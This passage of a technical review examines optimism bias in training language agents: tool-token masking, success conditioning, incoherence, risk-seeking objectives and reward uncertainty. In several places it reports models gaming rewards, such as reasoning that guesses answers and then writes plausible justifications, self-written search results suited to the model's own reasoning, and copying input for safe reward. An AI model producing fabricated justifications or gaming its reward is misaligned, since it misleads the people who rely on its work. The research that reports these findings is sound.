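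In multi-turn work, the model's text alternates with text from elsewhere. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a query between two markers, the system inserts the top three passages from the search, and the model continues. It can take at most four actions. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

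Write aₜ for what the model writes at turn t, oₜ for what comes back, and hₜ for all the text before that turn. The probability of a transcript is

p(transcript) = p(x) · Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · Π p(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, runs the model with its tools and collects transcripts. It then raises the probability of the model's actions in transcripts that scored above average and lowers it in those that scored below. The replies arrive at their true frequencies, because the environment produces them. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MRC-MMAgent*, write out the gradient for an agent that uses search and image tools. As long as the environment's behavior does not depend on the model's parameters, its terms vanish:

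∇ log p(transcript) = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The environment's probabilities also cancel from the KL penalty, so training with this penalty uses the variational form in practice. An agent that bets on a fair coin flip during training loses half the time, and those losses count in full.

Reweighting whole transcripts by exp(reward/β) is different because it treats replies like actions. A transcript gains probability if a web page happened to load or a user happened to be in a generous mood. A model that copies the actions in the reweighted transcripts learns the risk-seeking policy of exact conditioning.

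How much this optimism about luck matters depends on the tools and the rewards. A search engine over a fixed collection of documents returns the same passages for the same query, so its results don't depend on luck. If the only possible total rewards are 1 and 0, as in Tolpin's one-step problem, exact conditioning ranks actions by how often the reference model would succeed after taking them, which is usually sensible. A reversal like the one in the coin example requires both real chance and more than two possible total rewards.

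### Agentic Monte Carlo

Agentic Monte Carlo, the sampling method for models whose weights users cannot change, reweights whole transcripts. Hwang and colleagues include the environment's transitions in the policy and leave actions out of the notation, so a single probability covers both the model's message and the tool's reply. They therefore prove that the resulting posterior solves the KL-regularized problem over all distributions of transcripts, including those that change the probabilities of the tools' replies. This makes no difference if the tools are deterministic, but Hwang and colleagues say that tool interactions may be stochastic. In that case, no policy could produce the target distribution, because it would have to change those probabilities.

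A sampler, unlike a policy, can choose among attempts after seeing their outcomes. In the experiments, the method ran 15 attempts at each task and kept the one with the highest reward. If each attempt gambles on a separate fair coin flip, the chance that at least one wins is over 99.99%, so gambling is the right choice when the other 14 can be discarded. That may be reasonable when each attempt fills a shopping cart and only one cart is bought, but not when every attempt sends an email or spends money.

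Much of the measured benefit comes from this final choice. On the shopping benchmark, a Llama model with 11 billion parameters scored 0.159 with a single attempt, 0.562 with the best of 15 independent attempts and 0.625 with Agentic Monte Carlo. On the crafting game with GPT-5.1 as the agent, Agentic Monte Carlo scored 0.790 and the best of 15 scored 0.889, apparently because Agentic Monte Carlo dropped some attempts that would have succeeded.

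The small network that steers the attempts predicts average rewards, so if it were trained on ordinary attempts at the coin gamble, it would learn the true value of 0, as in the corrected backup. However, Hwang and colleagues trained it on only the best attempt at each task, out of three for shopping and science and out of eight for crafting. The best of three coin gambles is a win seven times in eight. A network trained on those would value the gamble at 2.25, so selecting the training data restores almost all the optimism of exact conditioning, which gives 2.31.

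Korbak had raised the general problem in a forum comment about choosing actions by their expected exponential reward. He warned that the "argmax is also over environment dynamics, not only over policy", so the agent in effect assumes that the best next state will follow. In another exchange, a commenter asked whether his Bayesian account of fine-tuning would apply to a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person, where the result depends on observations as well as the model's output. Korbak replied that a policy is then a collection of distributions, one for each state, and that each may collapse onto a single best action, which is arguably the aim of reinforcement learning. In his view, whether this collapse is a fault depends on whether you want a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

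His reply covers variety but not chance. Having a separate distribution for each state holds fixed every observation that has already arrived, but it does not determine how to value an action whose result is still unknown, which is where the exact and corrected backups differ.

### Leaving tool tokens out of the loss

The training code treats a transcript as one long string of tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token, including those that a tool inserted, so developers use a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count in the loss. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises training only on tokens the model wrote, and calls the result of doing otherwise "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning". *ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training models to query databases, keeps tool output in the context so that the model can use it in later turns, but masks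 it in the loss. Otherwise, training would reward the model for memorizing the rows that a database returned.

Without a mask, training can produce the optimism bias directly. If developers weight each transcript by exp(reward/β) and fit the model to all the tokens, including the tool replies, the model's predictions of those replies move towards the tilted beliefs from the control problem, in which favorable replies are more likely than they really are.

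Policy-gradient methods have a further problem, because they give below-average transcripts negative weights. When training lowers the probability of one of the model's own tokens, the model writes that token less often, so training lowers its probability less often. A tool keeps returning the same text whatever probability the model assigns it, so training keeps pushing that probability down.

Several groups have measured the effect of masking:

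- Jin and colleagues compared training with and without the mask on seven question-answering datasets. Average accuracy was 43.1% with it and 34.3% without it for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and 30.3% against 26.2% for one with 3 billion.
- In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a second language model plays the search engine. The average score was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it, and removing the mask made training unstable.
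- In *Tool-Star* (2025), which trains a model to use several tools together, the reward quickly collapsed to −1 without the mask.

These results support masking, but they are weak evidence about optimism. Jin and colleagues' search engine used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so the same query should always have returned the same passages. Masking probably helped there by removing meaningless updates.

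Masking and freezing the dynamics both leave the environment's probabilities out of the optimization, but they serve different purposes. The outputs of real tools have the same probabilities with or without a mask, and the mask only makes the computed gradient match the objective. A mask also can't correct a biased sample. If developers train only on transcripts in which the model got lucky, the loss on the model's own tokens still reinforces gambling.

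The rule against training on tool output is also too strict, because the harm comes from weighting that output by reward. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that work in a computer terminal. It applied the usual policy-gradient loss to the agent's commands and added an ordinary prediction loss on the terminal's output. The prediction loss is not weighted by reward and includes failed attempts, so the model learns how the terminal actually responds.

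On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, this raised the share solved in a single attempt from 2.70% to 5.17% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.17% to 10.79% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A model that had first learned from expert demonstrations barely improved, from 7.64% to 7.87%. The trained models also became much better at predicting the terminal's responses to another agent's commands, while policy-gradient training alone hardly changed this ability.

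Shrivastava and colleagues gave the extra loss a weight of 0.05. At a weight of 0.2, some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains only on selected replies and limits the influence of hard-to-predict tokens, on the grounds that fitting noise wastes capacity.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) removed the mask earlier, while the model was still imitating example transcripts, and then ran ordinary GRPO. On a single attempt, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 7.2% of TerminalBench-2.0 tasks, up from 5.6% with the usual masking, but an 8-billion-parameter model solved 11.0%, down from 12.3%. With 16 attempts per task, both models solved more than they did with the usual masking. They also found that imitating actions alone left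 a model worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before training.

### When the model plays its own environment

This analysis assumes that the model's parameters do not affect the environment. That assumption fails when developers save money by having the model in training also play the user or the search engine. The replies are then the model's own tokens, so the whole conversation is a single generation with deterministic dynamics. Exact conditioning and the variational form again give the same target, but in that target the simulated user is unusually easy to please.

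Suppose an assistant can make a bold offer or a modest one. Half of real customers accept the bold offer, for a reward of +3, and half reject it, for a reward of −3. The modest offer always earns 1. If the model also writes the customer's reply during training, this is the same situation as the "heads" and "tails" example. The model would earn 2.56 on average in training, where its optimism is accurate, but 0.21 with real customers after deployment, where its optimism is false.

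Masking the simulated customer's tokens would not fully solve this, because the two roles share parameters and training one can change the other. Wang and colleagues' agent is similar in that one network acts as both a solver and an inspector of the solver's work. They show that crediting only one role's tokens generally changes the objective, because the model also chooses the other role's tokens. Using a separate, frozen model as the customer would restore the fixed environment that the theory requires.

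However, freezing can hurt performance. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models to write their own search results and then answer from them. When a frozen copy of the original model supplied the results instead, the average score fell from 35.2 to 21.9 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 43.1 to 22.4 for one with 8 billion. The trained models may have become better at recalling facts, or they may have learned to write whatever suited their own reasoning.

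Replacing the search results that the models wrote themselves with real ones helps separate these explanations. With up to three real searches per question, three of the four models improved, so their skills evidently carried over to a real search engine. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rose from 30.2 to 47.9. The larger Llama model fell from 43.1 to 35.5, which suggests that it had adapted to the results it wrote itself.

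Fan and colleagues also tested whether masking the self-written results improved training. It helped when the reward was for correct answers. When the reward was for agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, three of the four models did better without the mask. The theory does not require a mask for self-written results, because the model chooses those tokens. But the majority-vote models, which wrote their own search results and were graded against their own answers, relied too heavily on what they already knew and adapted poorly to real search. Almost all of them made just one query per question, and the two tested with real search results scored slightly lower than they did with self-written ones.

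## Training on successful attempts

A simple way to improve a language model is to have it attempt many problems, keep the attempts that worked and train it to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning. Given a starting policy π₀, its target is

π₊(a | s) = P(action a | state s, the attempt succeeded)

with the probabilities taken over attempts made by π₀. Let u(s, a) be the chance that an attempt succeeds after action a in state s if π₀ chooses all the later actions, and let u(s) be its average over π₀'s actions. Bayes' rule then gives

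π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · u(s, a) / u(s)

Training on successful attempts is exact conditioning with a yes-or-no result in place of the exponentiated reward. Developers use several methods of this kind under other names. In rejection sampling with fine-tuning, they sample several answers to each prompt, discard the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest. STaR applies this to reasoning. The model writes out its steps, and training keeps only the solutions that end in the right answer. A Decision Transformer trains on all recorded episodes and selects for success only at run time. It learns to predict the next action from the episode so far and the total reward (the return) that the episode went on to earn. The user then enters a high return, and the network produces the actions that usually preceded it.

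### Counting on luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling task to show how training on successful attempts can go wrong. The task has three actions. One always returns 1, another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also loses on average. The data come from a policy that chooses among the three uniformly at random.

Suppose you ask a Decision Transformer for a return of 1. Of the episodes that returned 1, two thirds used the sure action, and one third used the gamble and won. A perfect imitator therefore gambles a third of the time and averages ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−2.5) = −0.17, although the sure action always returns 1. More data can't fix this, because those proportions are correct. The error arises because the episodes it imitates exclude every losing gamble.

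Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way reliably achieves the goal it is given only if conditioning on that goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged, and so creates no optimism bias.

The ESPER method replaces each episode's return with a number that does not depend on luck. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. Training rewards it for clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes it for clusters that help a second network predict the environment's next state. If a cluster contained only winning gambles, the second network could use it to predict the win, so the penalty pushes winning and losing gambles into the same cluster. ESPER then labels every episode with the average return of its cluster and trains a policy to predict actions from these labels. In the gambling task, the gamble with an average return of −2.5 gets that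 label whether it wins or loses, and a request for a return of 1 produces only the sure action. Like the corrected backup, ESPER averages over chance before it compares actions.

The other two tests were games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it failed to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the data came from a strong player and half from one that always played in that column. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent got a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The table gives the best average return for each method, out of a maximum of 1. CQL is a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the same data.

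| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four is doubtful because Paster and colleagues also write that return conditioning never exceeded 0.2 on this game, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER did better whichever figure is correct. On 2048, ESPER improved when the data increased from 5% to 100% of five million steps, but return conditioning did not.

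ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. In a deterministic environment, ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning because there is no luck to remove.

### Why the success rate cannot fall

Russo proves a result that seems to contradict this one: exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate, even when the environment is random. For a single decision, the proof takes one line. The new policy's success rate is the average of u(a) under π₊, which is

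Σ π₀(a) · u(a)² / u = u + Var(u) / u

Here u without an argument is the old success rate, and Var(u) is the variance of u(a) over the old policy's actions. A variance is never negative, so the success rate cannot fall. Over many steps, the same gain is available in every state, and later gains add to earlier ones.

The theorem also identifies the optimization problem that success conditioning solves. Trust-region methods improve a policy by maximizing an estimate of the gain while limiting how far the policy may move. Success conditioning turns out to be the exact solution to such a problem, with the distance measured by the χ² divergence:

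χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(a) · (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)²

Developers usually choose the limit themselves. Here the data set it, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence: the variance of u(s, a) over the old policy's actions, divided by u(s)². It measures how much the choice of action matters to success. (The problem adds up both the distance and the limit over states, weighted by how often successful attempts visit them.)

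In every state, three quantities are equal: the relative gain from switching to π₊ for one step, the χ² distance between π₊ and π₀, and the action-influence. This is the action-influence identity. It holds because π₊/π₀ − 1 equals (u(s, a) − u(s))/u(s), and each of the three quantities is the average square of that number. Developers can therefore estimate the gain from the two models' probabilities, without running or grading new attempts.

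The identity also implies that the method improves a policy only slightly when its actions succeed at similar rates. Russo considers two slot-machine arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a policy that pulls them equally often. The better arm produces 50.5% of the successes, so conditioning on success raises the probability of pulling it to 0.505 and the success rate from 0.500 to 0.50005. The relative gain, the χ² distance and the action-influence all equal 0.0001. Always pulling the better arm would raise the success rate to 0.505, a hundred times the improvement.

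One round also adds little probability to rare actions. Since u(s, a) cannot exceed 1, the round multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/u(s), so an agent that already succeeds half the time can at most double the probability of any action. A fixed KL limit allows larger increases for rare actions. Russo shows that an action with a small probability δ can rise to a probability of order √δ under a fixed χ² limit, and of order 1/log(1/δ) under a fixed KL limit. If δ is one in 10,000, the new probabilities are about 1% and 11%, ignoring constant factors.

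These results assume perfect imitation, but real networks imitate imperfectly. In random environments, they also learn from an unrepresentative sample, because lucky attempts visit different states than the trained policy will. Russo shows that the success rate changes as a result by at most √(M · Δ/2), where Δ is the excess prediction loss and M grows when the policy reaches states that are rare among the successes. When a language model writes a single response, the environment is deterministic and M is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 per response changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

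### When success is not the goal

Paster and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of the best one, while Russo compares it with the policy that produced the data. In the gambling task, ESPER could be steered to average returns between −5 and 1, which suggests that the third action averages −5. Random play would then average about −2.2, so even the −0.17 was an improvement on it. The data for 2048 mixed games by an expert and a random player. The reward there is already yes-or-no, so return conditioning should have beaten the average of that data. It still fell short of ESPER because a lucky win by the random player counted as much as a skilled one.

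Actual harm requires a success criterion that differs from the goal. If the goal is a high average reward, Russo's faithful criterion rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each attempt a success with a probability equal to its rescaled reward. The success rate is then the average reward, so conditioning cannot lower it. Any other criterion is a proxy. The coin example, with its choice between a sure 1 and a fair toss for +3 or −3, shows how much the criterion matters:

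| What counts as a success | Gambles after training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.50 |
| A label with probability (reward + 3)/6 (faithful) | 43% | 0.57 |
| Reward above 0 | 33% | 0.67 |
| A label with probability exp(reward − 3) | 79% | 0.21 |
| Reward above 2 | 100% | 0.00 |

The fourth row is control as inference at temperature 1, with the optimality variable as the label. Russo's theorem applies to it, and the probability of being "optimal" rises from 32% to 42%. The average reward still falls by more than half, because a higher probability of being optimal in this sense does not imply a higher average reward.

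Russo gives a formula for the effect of a proxy. The gain in true reward from one step under the proxy, divided by the gain under the faithful criterion, is

√(action-influence of the proxy / action-influence of the faithful criterion) × correlation

where the correlation is between the two criteria's values for the available actions. A proxy can therefore help by separating the actions more sharply, provided it ranks them well. With only two actions, the correlation is either 1 or −1. The threshold at 0 ranks the actions correctly and gives 2.3 times the faithful gain. The exponential label separates them more sharply still but ranks them the wrong way round, so it produces a loss four times as large as the faithful gain.

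Developers often set thresholds on continuous rewards, for example by training on the top few percent of responses. Russo's illustration has 100 arms. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good arm succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30%, so their success rates differ more than their average rewards. With a threshold of 0.99, the good arm succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the volatile arm 6%. Moderately high thresholds worked better than the faithful criterion in this example, but very high ones made the policy worse than before training.

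For language models, a high threshold can favor luck over reliability only when the environment or the grader is random.

### Incoherence

Success conditioning can also fall short in a deterministic environment. The quantity u(s, a) assumes that the old policy makes all the later choices, but the new policy will make them, and will usually do better. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, call this mismatch incoherence. They measure it by the KL divergence between a policy and a second policy that chooses each action according to how well the first does afterwards.

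Their example is a mountain race. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest path, and each path forks once. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to a slow finish, which counts as a success with probability ¾. If the prior picks at random at every fork, the ridge succeeds half the time and the forest ¾ of the time. The policy conditioned on success therefore takes the ridge with probability only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 40%. It should take the ridge every time, because once there it always picks the safe branch, since no successful run went into the chasm.

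The remedy is to run the new policy, collect its attempts and condition on success again. In this race, the probability of taking the ridge after n rounds is 1/(1 + 2 · 0.75ⁿ), which is 40% after one round, 47% after two and 90% after ten. The overall success rate starts at 62.5% and rises to 85%, 87% and 97% after the same numbers of rounds. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining removes incoherence in the limit. In a deterministic environment, n rounds give the same policy as a single round with the temperature divided by n. Their experiments cover only toy problems, so how much incoherence harms a large model's performance remains unmeasured.

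In random environments, the two procedures give different policies. More rounds can do harm, as in the coin example, even though each round raises the probability of being optimal.

KL-regularized fine-tuning has the same feature by design. If the reward is the log of the success probability and β is 1, its target distribution is the policy after one round, which takes the ridge 40% of the time. Always choosing the safe branch on the ridge incurs a KL penalty of log 2, about 0.69, while taking the forest lowers the reward by only 0.29. A language model trained this way will underuse an opening that its reference model usually fails to complete correctly, even if the trained model would succeed.

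### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR and similar methods keep any solution with the right final answer, including those that reached it by luck. *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the correct solutions from various language models. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six types of flawed reasoning in the output of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on final answers. In one type, the "miracle steps" of the title, the correct result appears after reasoning that human annotators could not connect to it. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model, notes that multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because a guess is often right.

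*The Policy Cliff* (2025) attributes these solutions to a reward that depends only on the final answer. Every route to that answer gets the same reward, so a model can guess or recall the answer first and then write a plausible justification.

Unlike a lucky outcome in the gambling task, a lucky guess here will be right every time the model repeats it on that problem, because the answer key is fixed. Success conditioning raises the success rate on the training problems, as Russo's theorem requires. Performance suffers on new problems, where the memorized guess is useless and the habit of guessing succeeds only at chance.

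Whether training makes bad reasoning more common depends on how often that reasoning reaches the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely as long as it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The same holds for success conditioning. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound ones are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. Unsound solutions make up 25% of the correct ones, so their share falls from 50% to 25% after one round of training and to 10% after two. If the unsound solutions instead used a shortcut that was right 95% of the time, their share would grow.

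The evidence from *FAPO* fits both parts of this argument. Flawed solutions were most common early in training and became much rarer, but they persisted. They sped up learning early on, when the model could rarely produce a sound solution, but later held learning back by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. A grader that checks the steps would bring the success criterion closer to the goal.

### Risk-seeking on purpose

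Some recent methods for language models change the objective so that rare successes count for more. The simplest maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several training algorithms maximize some increasing function of the probability p of a correct answer, averaged over prompts. Basic policy-gradient training maximizes p itself, rejection sampling with fine-tuning approximately maximizes log p, and GRPO approximately maximizes the arcsine of √p. Under the logarithm, a small increase in p counts 50 times as much on a prompt with p = 1% as on one with p = 50%. Under GRPO's function it counts about 5 times as much, and under basic training it counts the same.

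Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximize log p deliberately. Their method, MaxRL, rests on the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

in which (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The gradient of log p is the average gradient over successful attempts, so MaxRL divides the sum over successes by the number of successes, where the ordinary method divides by the number of attempts. With N attempts per prompt, this gives the gradient of the first N terms exactly, on average. It also stops easy prompts from dominating just because they produce more successes.

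On mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts with Qwen models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When a perfect checker could pick out a right answer from many attempts, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to get the same result. With a smaller model trained repeatedly on one fixed dataset, MaxRL improved more slowly than the other methods at first but overtook them after about 30 passes.

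Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm in principle, because a flexible enough model that reached the optimum would answer every prompt correctly under any of these functions. MaxRL's results show that the choice matters in practice, where models and training time are limited. The logarithm is not really risk-seeking, because it ranks policies by their success rate on any one prompt and favors balance across prompts. For example, success rates of 50% and 50% on two prompts score higher than 90% and 10%.

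Risk-seeking in the usual sense requires rewards with more than two values. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) maximize exponential utility with a negative risk parameter, k = −λ, so a larger λ gives high rewards more weight. They argue that a pretrained model starts out concentrated on a few familiar solutions, and that ordinary training tends to settle on the best of those. Their example is a bandit with 100 arms, each with a fixed reward, and a policy initially concentrated around an arm worth 0.6. Ordinary training kept the policy there, while training with λ of 4 or more found the arm worth 1. Very large values of λ slowed training. On six mathematics benchmarks, their version of GRPO raised the chance that at least one of many attempts was right, without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

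Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) extend MaxRL to continuous rewards in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximizes the average log probability of exceeding a threshold drawn at random from that range. They tested it by training a small Qwen model to speed up C++ programs, with the speedup as the reward and 0 for an incorrect program. The model could safely earn a reward of 1 by copying the input unchanged. At the start of training, 74.4% of its rewrites were incorrect and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. The model trained with GRPO learned to copy, so over 98% of its programs were correct and its average reward was just below 1. TailRL produced fewer correct programs but an average reward of 2.92. It did better than GRPO even on average reward, which GRPO is meant to maximize, because its risk-seeking objective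 kept the model exploring.

Sometimes only the best result matters. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single research problem and keep only its best solution, so failed attempts do no harm beyond the computation they use. They also use exponential utility, adjusting its strength during training because no constant value worked well across tasks. For about $500 per problem, an open model improved the best known bound on an Erdős problem and wrote a GPU program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to any system that samples many responses and returns the one with the highest score, since its performance depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. *CurveRL* (2026) concludes that no single utility function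 is best without a specific design objective.

In these experiments, the randomness is in what the model writes, and a program that ran fast once will run fast again, so training this way may help a model find better programs. The same objectives would be harmful if the randomness came from the environment. A model trained this way to trade shares, for example, would learn to take bad bets. In the coin example, without a KL penalty, maximizing average reward means always taking the sure payment. Exponential utility with λ = 1 would make the model gamble every time, for an average reward of 0, and TailRL, with rewards rescaled to its range, would make it gamble two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 0.33.

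## Uncertainty about the reward

In the coin example, the agent knew that the coin was fair, and more experience could not have taught it anything else about the coin. Often, though, an agent is unsure what an action will earn because it has never tried that action. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and trying the action can remove it. A language model's reward model has the same problem with any response unlike those in its training data. It usually gives only a single score, so a well-supported 0.8 looks the same as a guess of 0.8.

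### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the framework in Levine's tutorial does not account for epistemic uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know the true rewards puts its average estimate of each one into the exponential. An action whose reward is certainly 0 then gets the same weight as one whose reward is equally likely to be +2 or −2. As a result, the framework's "posterior" is not the probability that an action is the best one given what the agent has seen.

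The example has N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. Each of the others gives slightly less than 1. Trying the second action once reveals which reward it gives. The measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the second action's reward from the start.

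The best strategy is to try the second action at once. If it gives a reward of +2, the agent has lost nothing. If it gives −2, the agent has lost 3 and switches to the first action, so the average regret is 1.5. In each round, Thompson sampling draws a possible world at random according to the agent's current beliefs and acts as if that world were real. If the second action is good, the agent wastes one round on average before trying it and loses 1. If it is bad, the agent still tries it eventually and loses 3, so the average regret is 2.

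Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the usual framework, does much worse. The agent rarely tries the unknown action because its average reward is 0, while the other N − 1 actions are worth about 1. The agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature, which is infinite and makes it choose uniformly at random.

K-learning, which O'Donoghue had proposed earlier, fixes this by taking the exponential before the average. At temperature τ, the unknown action is then worth τ · log E[exp(r/τ)], or τ · log cosh(2/τ), which is the coin formula with 2 in place of 3. The regret is at most 2.2. With ten actions, the chance of trying the unknown action in the first round is:

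| Temperature | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 99.9% |

Lowering the temperature makes soft Q-learning rely more on its current estimates, while it makes K-learning explore more. At a temperature of 0.1, soft Q-learning would take about 198,000 rounds on average to try the action once.

The arithmetic that made the agent gamble on the coin is useful here, because a bad result teaches the agent to stop. K-learning's bonus for an action shrinks as the agent repeats it. After the agent has taken the action n times in a given state, the bonus is roughly σ²/(2τn), where σ is a constant and τ is the temperature. At a fixed temperature, the bonus after 100 tries is a hundredth of the bonus after one.

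### DeepSea

Exploration is harder when the agent must take several unrewarding steps in a row. DeepSea, a test environment designed for this, is a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. There is a small penalty for moving right and none for moving left. The only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent can reach only by going right every time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes on a grid of depth 20.

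O'Donoghue and colleagues found that soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with the depth of the grid, while Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on large grids. They got similar results when they replaced the tables of values with small neural networks and used an ensemble of 20 networks to estimate uncertainty. They acknowledge that the usual framework has produced strong algorithms for problems where exploration is not the bottleneck.

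In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) argue that the optimality variable should represent the probability, given the agent's beliefs, that the optimal policy would visit a particular state and take a particular action there. They illustrate this with a chain of states whose last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. At each earlier state, the agent can move on for a tiny penalty or leave with zero reward. The only sensible plans are to leave at once or go all the way to the end.

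Suppose the agent moves on at each state with the probability that moving on is optimal, which is 50%. It then reaches the end of a chain of length L about once in 2^L episodes, because it often stops partway, which is never optimal. A better rule takes the agent's earlier moves into account. If the agent has already moved on once, and that was optimal, then the final reward must be +1, so it should continue with certainty. With this rule, the agent reaches the end in two episodes on average, whatever the length of the chain.

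Computing these probabilities exactly is intractable, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with VAPOR. Like K-learning, VAPOR combines an uncertainty bonus with a reward for random choices, but it sets a separate temperature for each state and action. It learned fastest of the methods they compared on DeepSea. On 57 Atari games, an agent with a simplified version of VAPOR added matched the original agent's peak performance in about half as many frames.

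In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, O'Donoghue (2023) has the agent learn the temperature used in K-learning. A low temperature increases the uncertainty bonus, and a high one increases the reward for random choices. The algorithm picks the temperature that minimizes the total, which keeps the agent from being more optimistic than necessary.

### The effective reward

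Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model of human preferences.) They replace the single score with a probability distribution p over the rewards that response y might deserve, and ask which single number, the effective reward, should represent this distribution in the KL-regularized objective.

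If the reward were known to be r, the probability that the response is optimal would be exp(r/β). Since r is uncertain, average over p:

P(O = 1 | y) = E[exp(r/β)]

A response with a known reward R would have the probability exp(R/β). Setting the two equal and solving for R gives the optimistic effective reward:

R₊ = β · log E[exp(r/β)]

Like the exact backup, this is never below the average, so uncertainty makes a response look better.

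The pessimistic version starts from an imagined adversary who may replace p with any other distribution q, but pays β times the KL divergence from p for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest value of E_q[r] + β · KL(q‖p) that the adversary can reach. The best choice for the adversary is to multiply p by exp(−r/β) and renormalize, which leaves

R₋ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is never above the average. If p is Gaussian, the two formulas become

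R₊ = mean + variance/(2β) and R₋ = mean − variance/(2β)

O'Donoghue uses the optimistic formula for exploration. For other distributions, both versions of the formula have further terms. A long upper tail, for example, raises both, because the leading skewness term has the same sign in each.

Take a response whose reward has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and compare it with a response whose reward is certainly 1.0. The variance is 0.25. If the reference model finds the two equally likely, the target distribution treats the uncertain one as follows:

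| β | Treatment of uncertainty | Effective reward | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Optimistic | 2.05 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | Average only | 0.80 | 12% |
| 0.1 | Pessimistic | −0.45 | under 0.0001% |
| 1 | Optimistic | 0.925 | 48% |
| 1 | Average only | 0.80 | 45% |
| 1 | Pessimistic | 0.675 | 42% |

The sign of the variance term has little effect at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it determines which response is more probable under the target. The effective reward contains variance/(2β), and the target divides the reward by β again, so halving β quadruples the effect of uncertainty on the log odds. With the optimistic sign, the uncertain response is more probable whenever β is below 0.625.

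### Why ordinary fine-tuning adds no bonus

The main objection to applying this result to language models is that standard fine-tuning never averages over p. The reward model produces a single score, and the target weights each response by exp(score/β), so a score of 0.8 has the same effect whether the standard deviation is 0.5 or zero. The predicted optimistic bonus therefore applies to a method that developers don't normally use.

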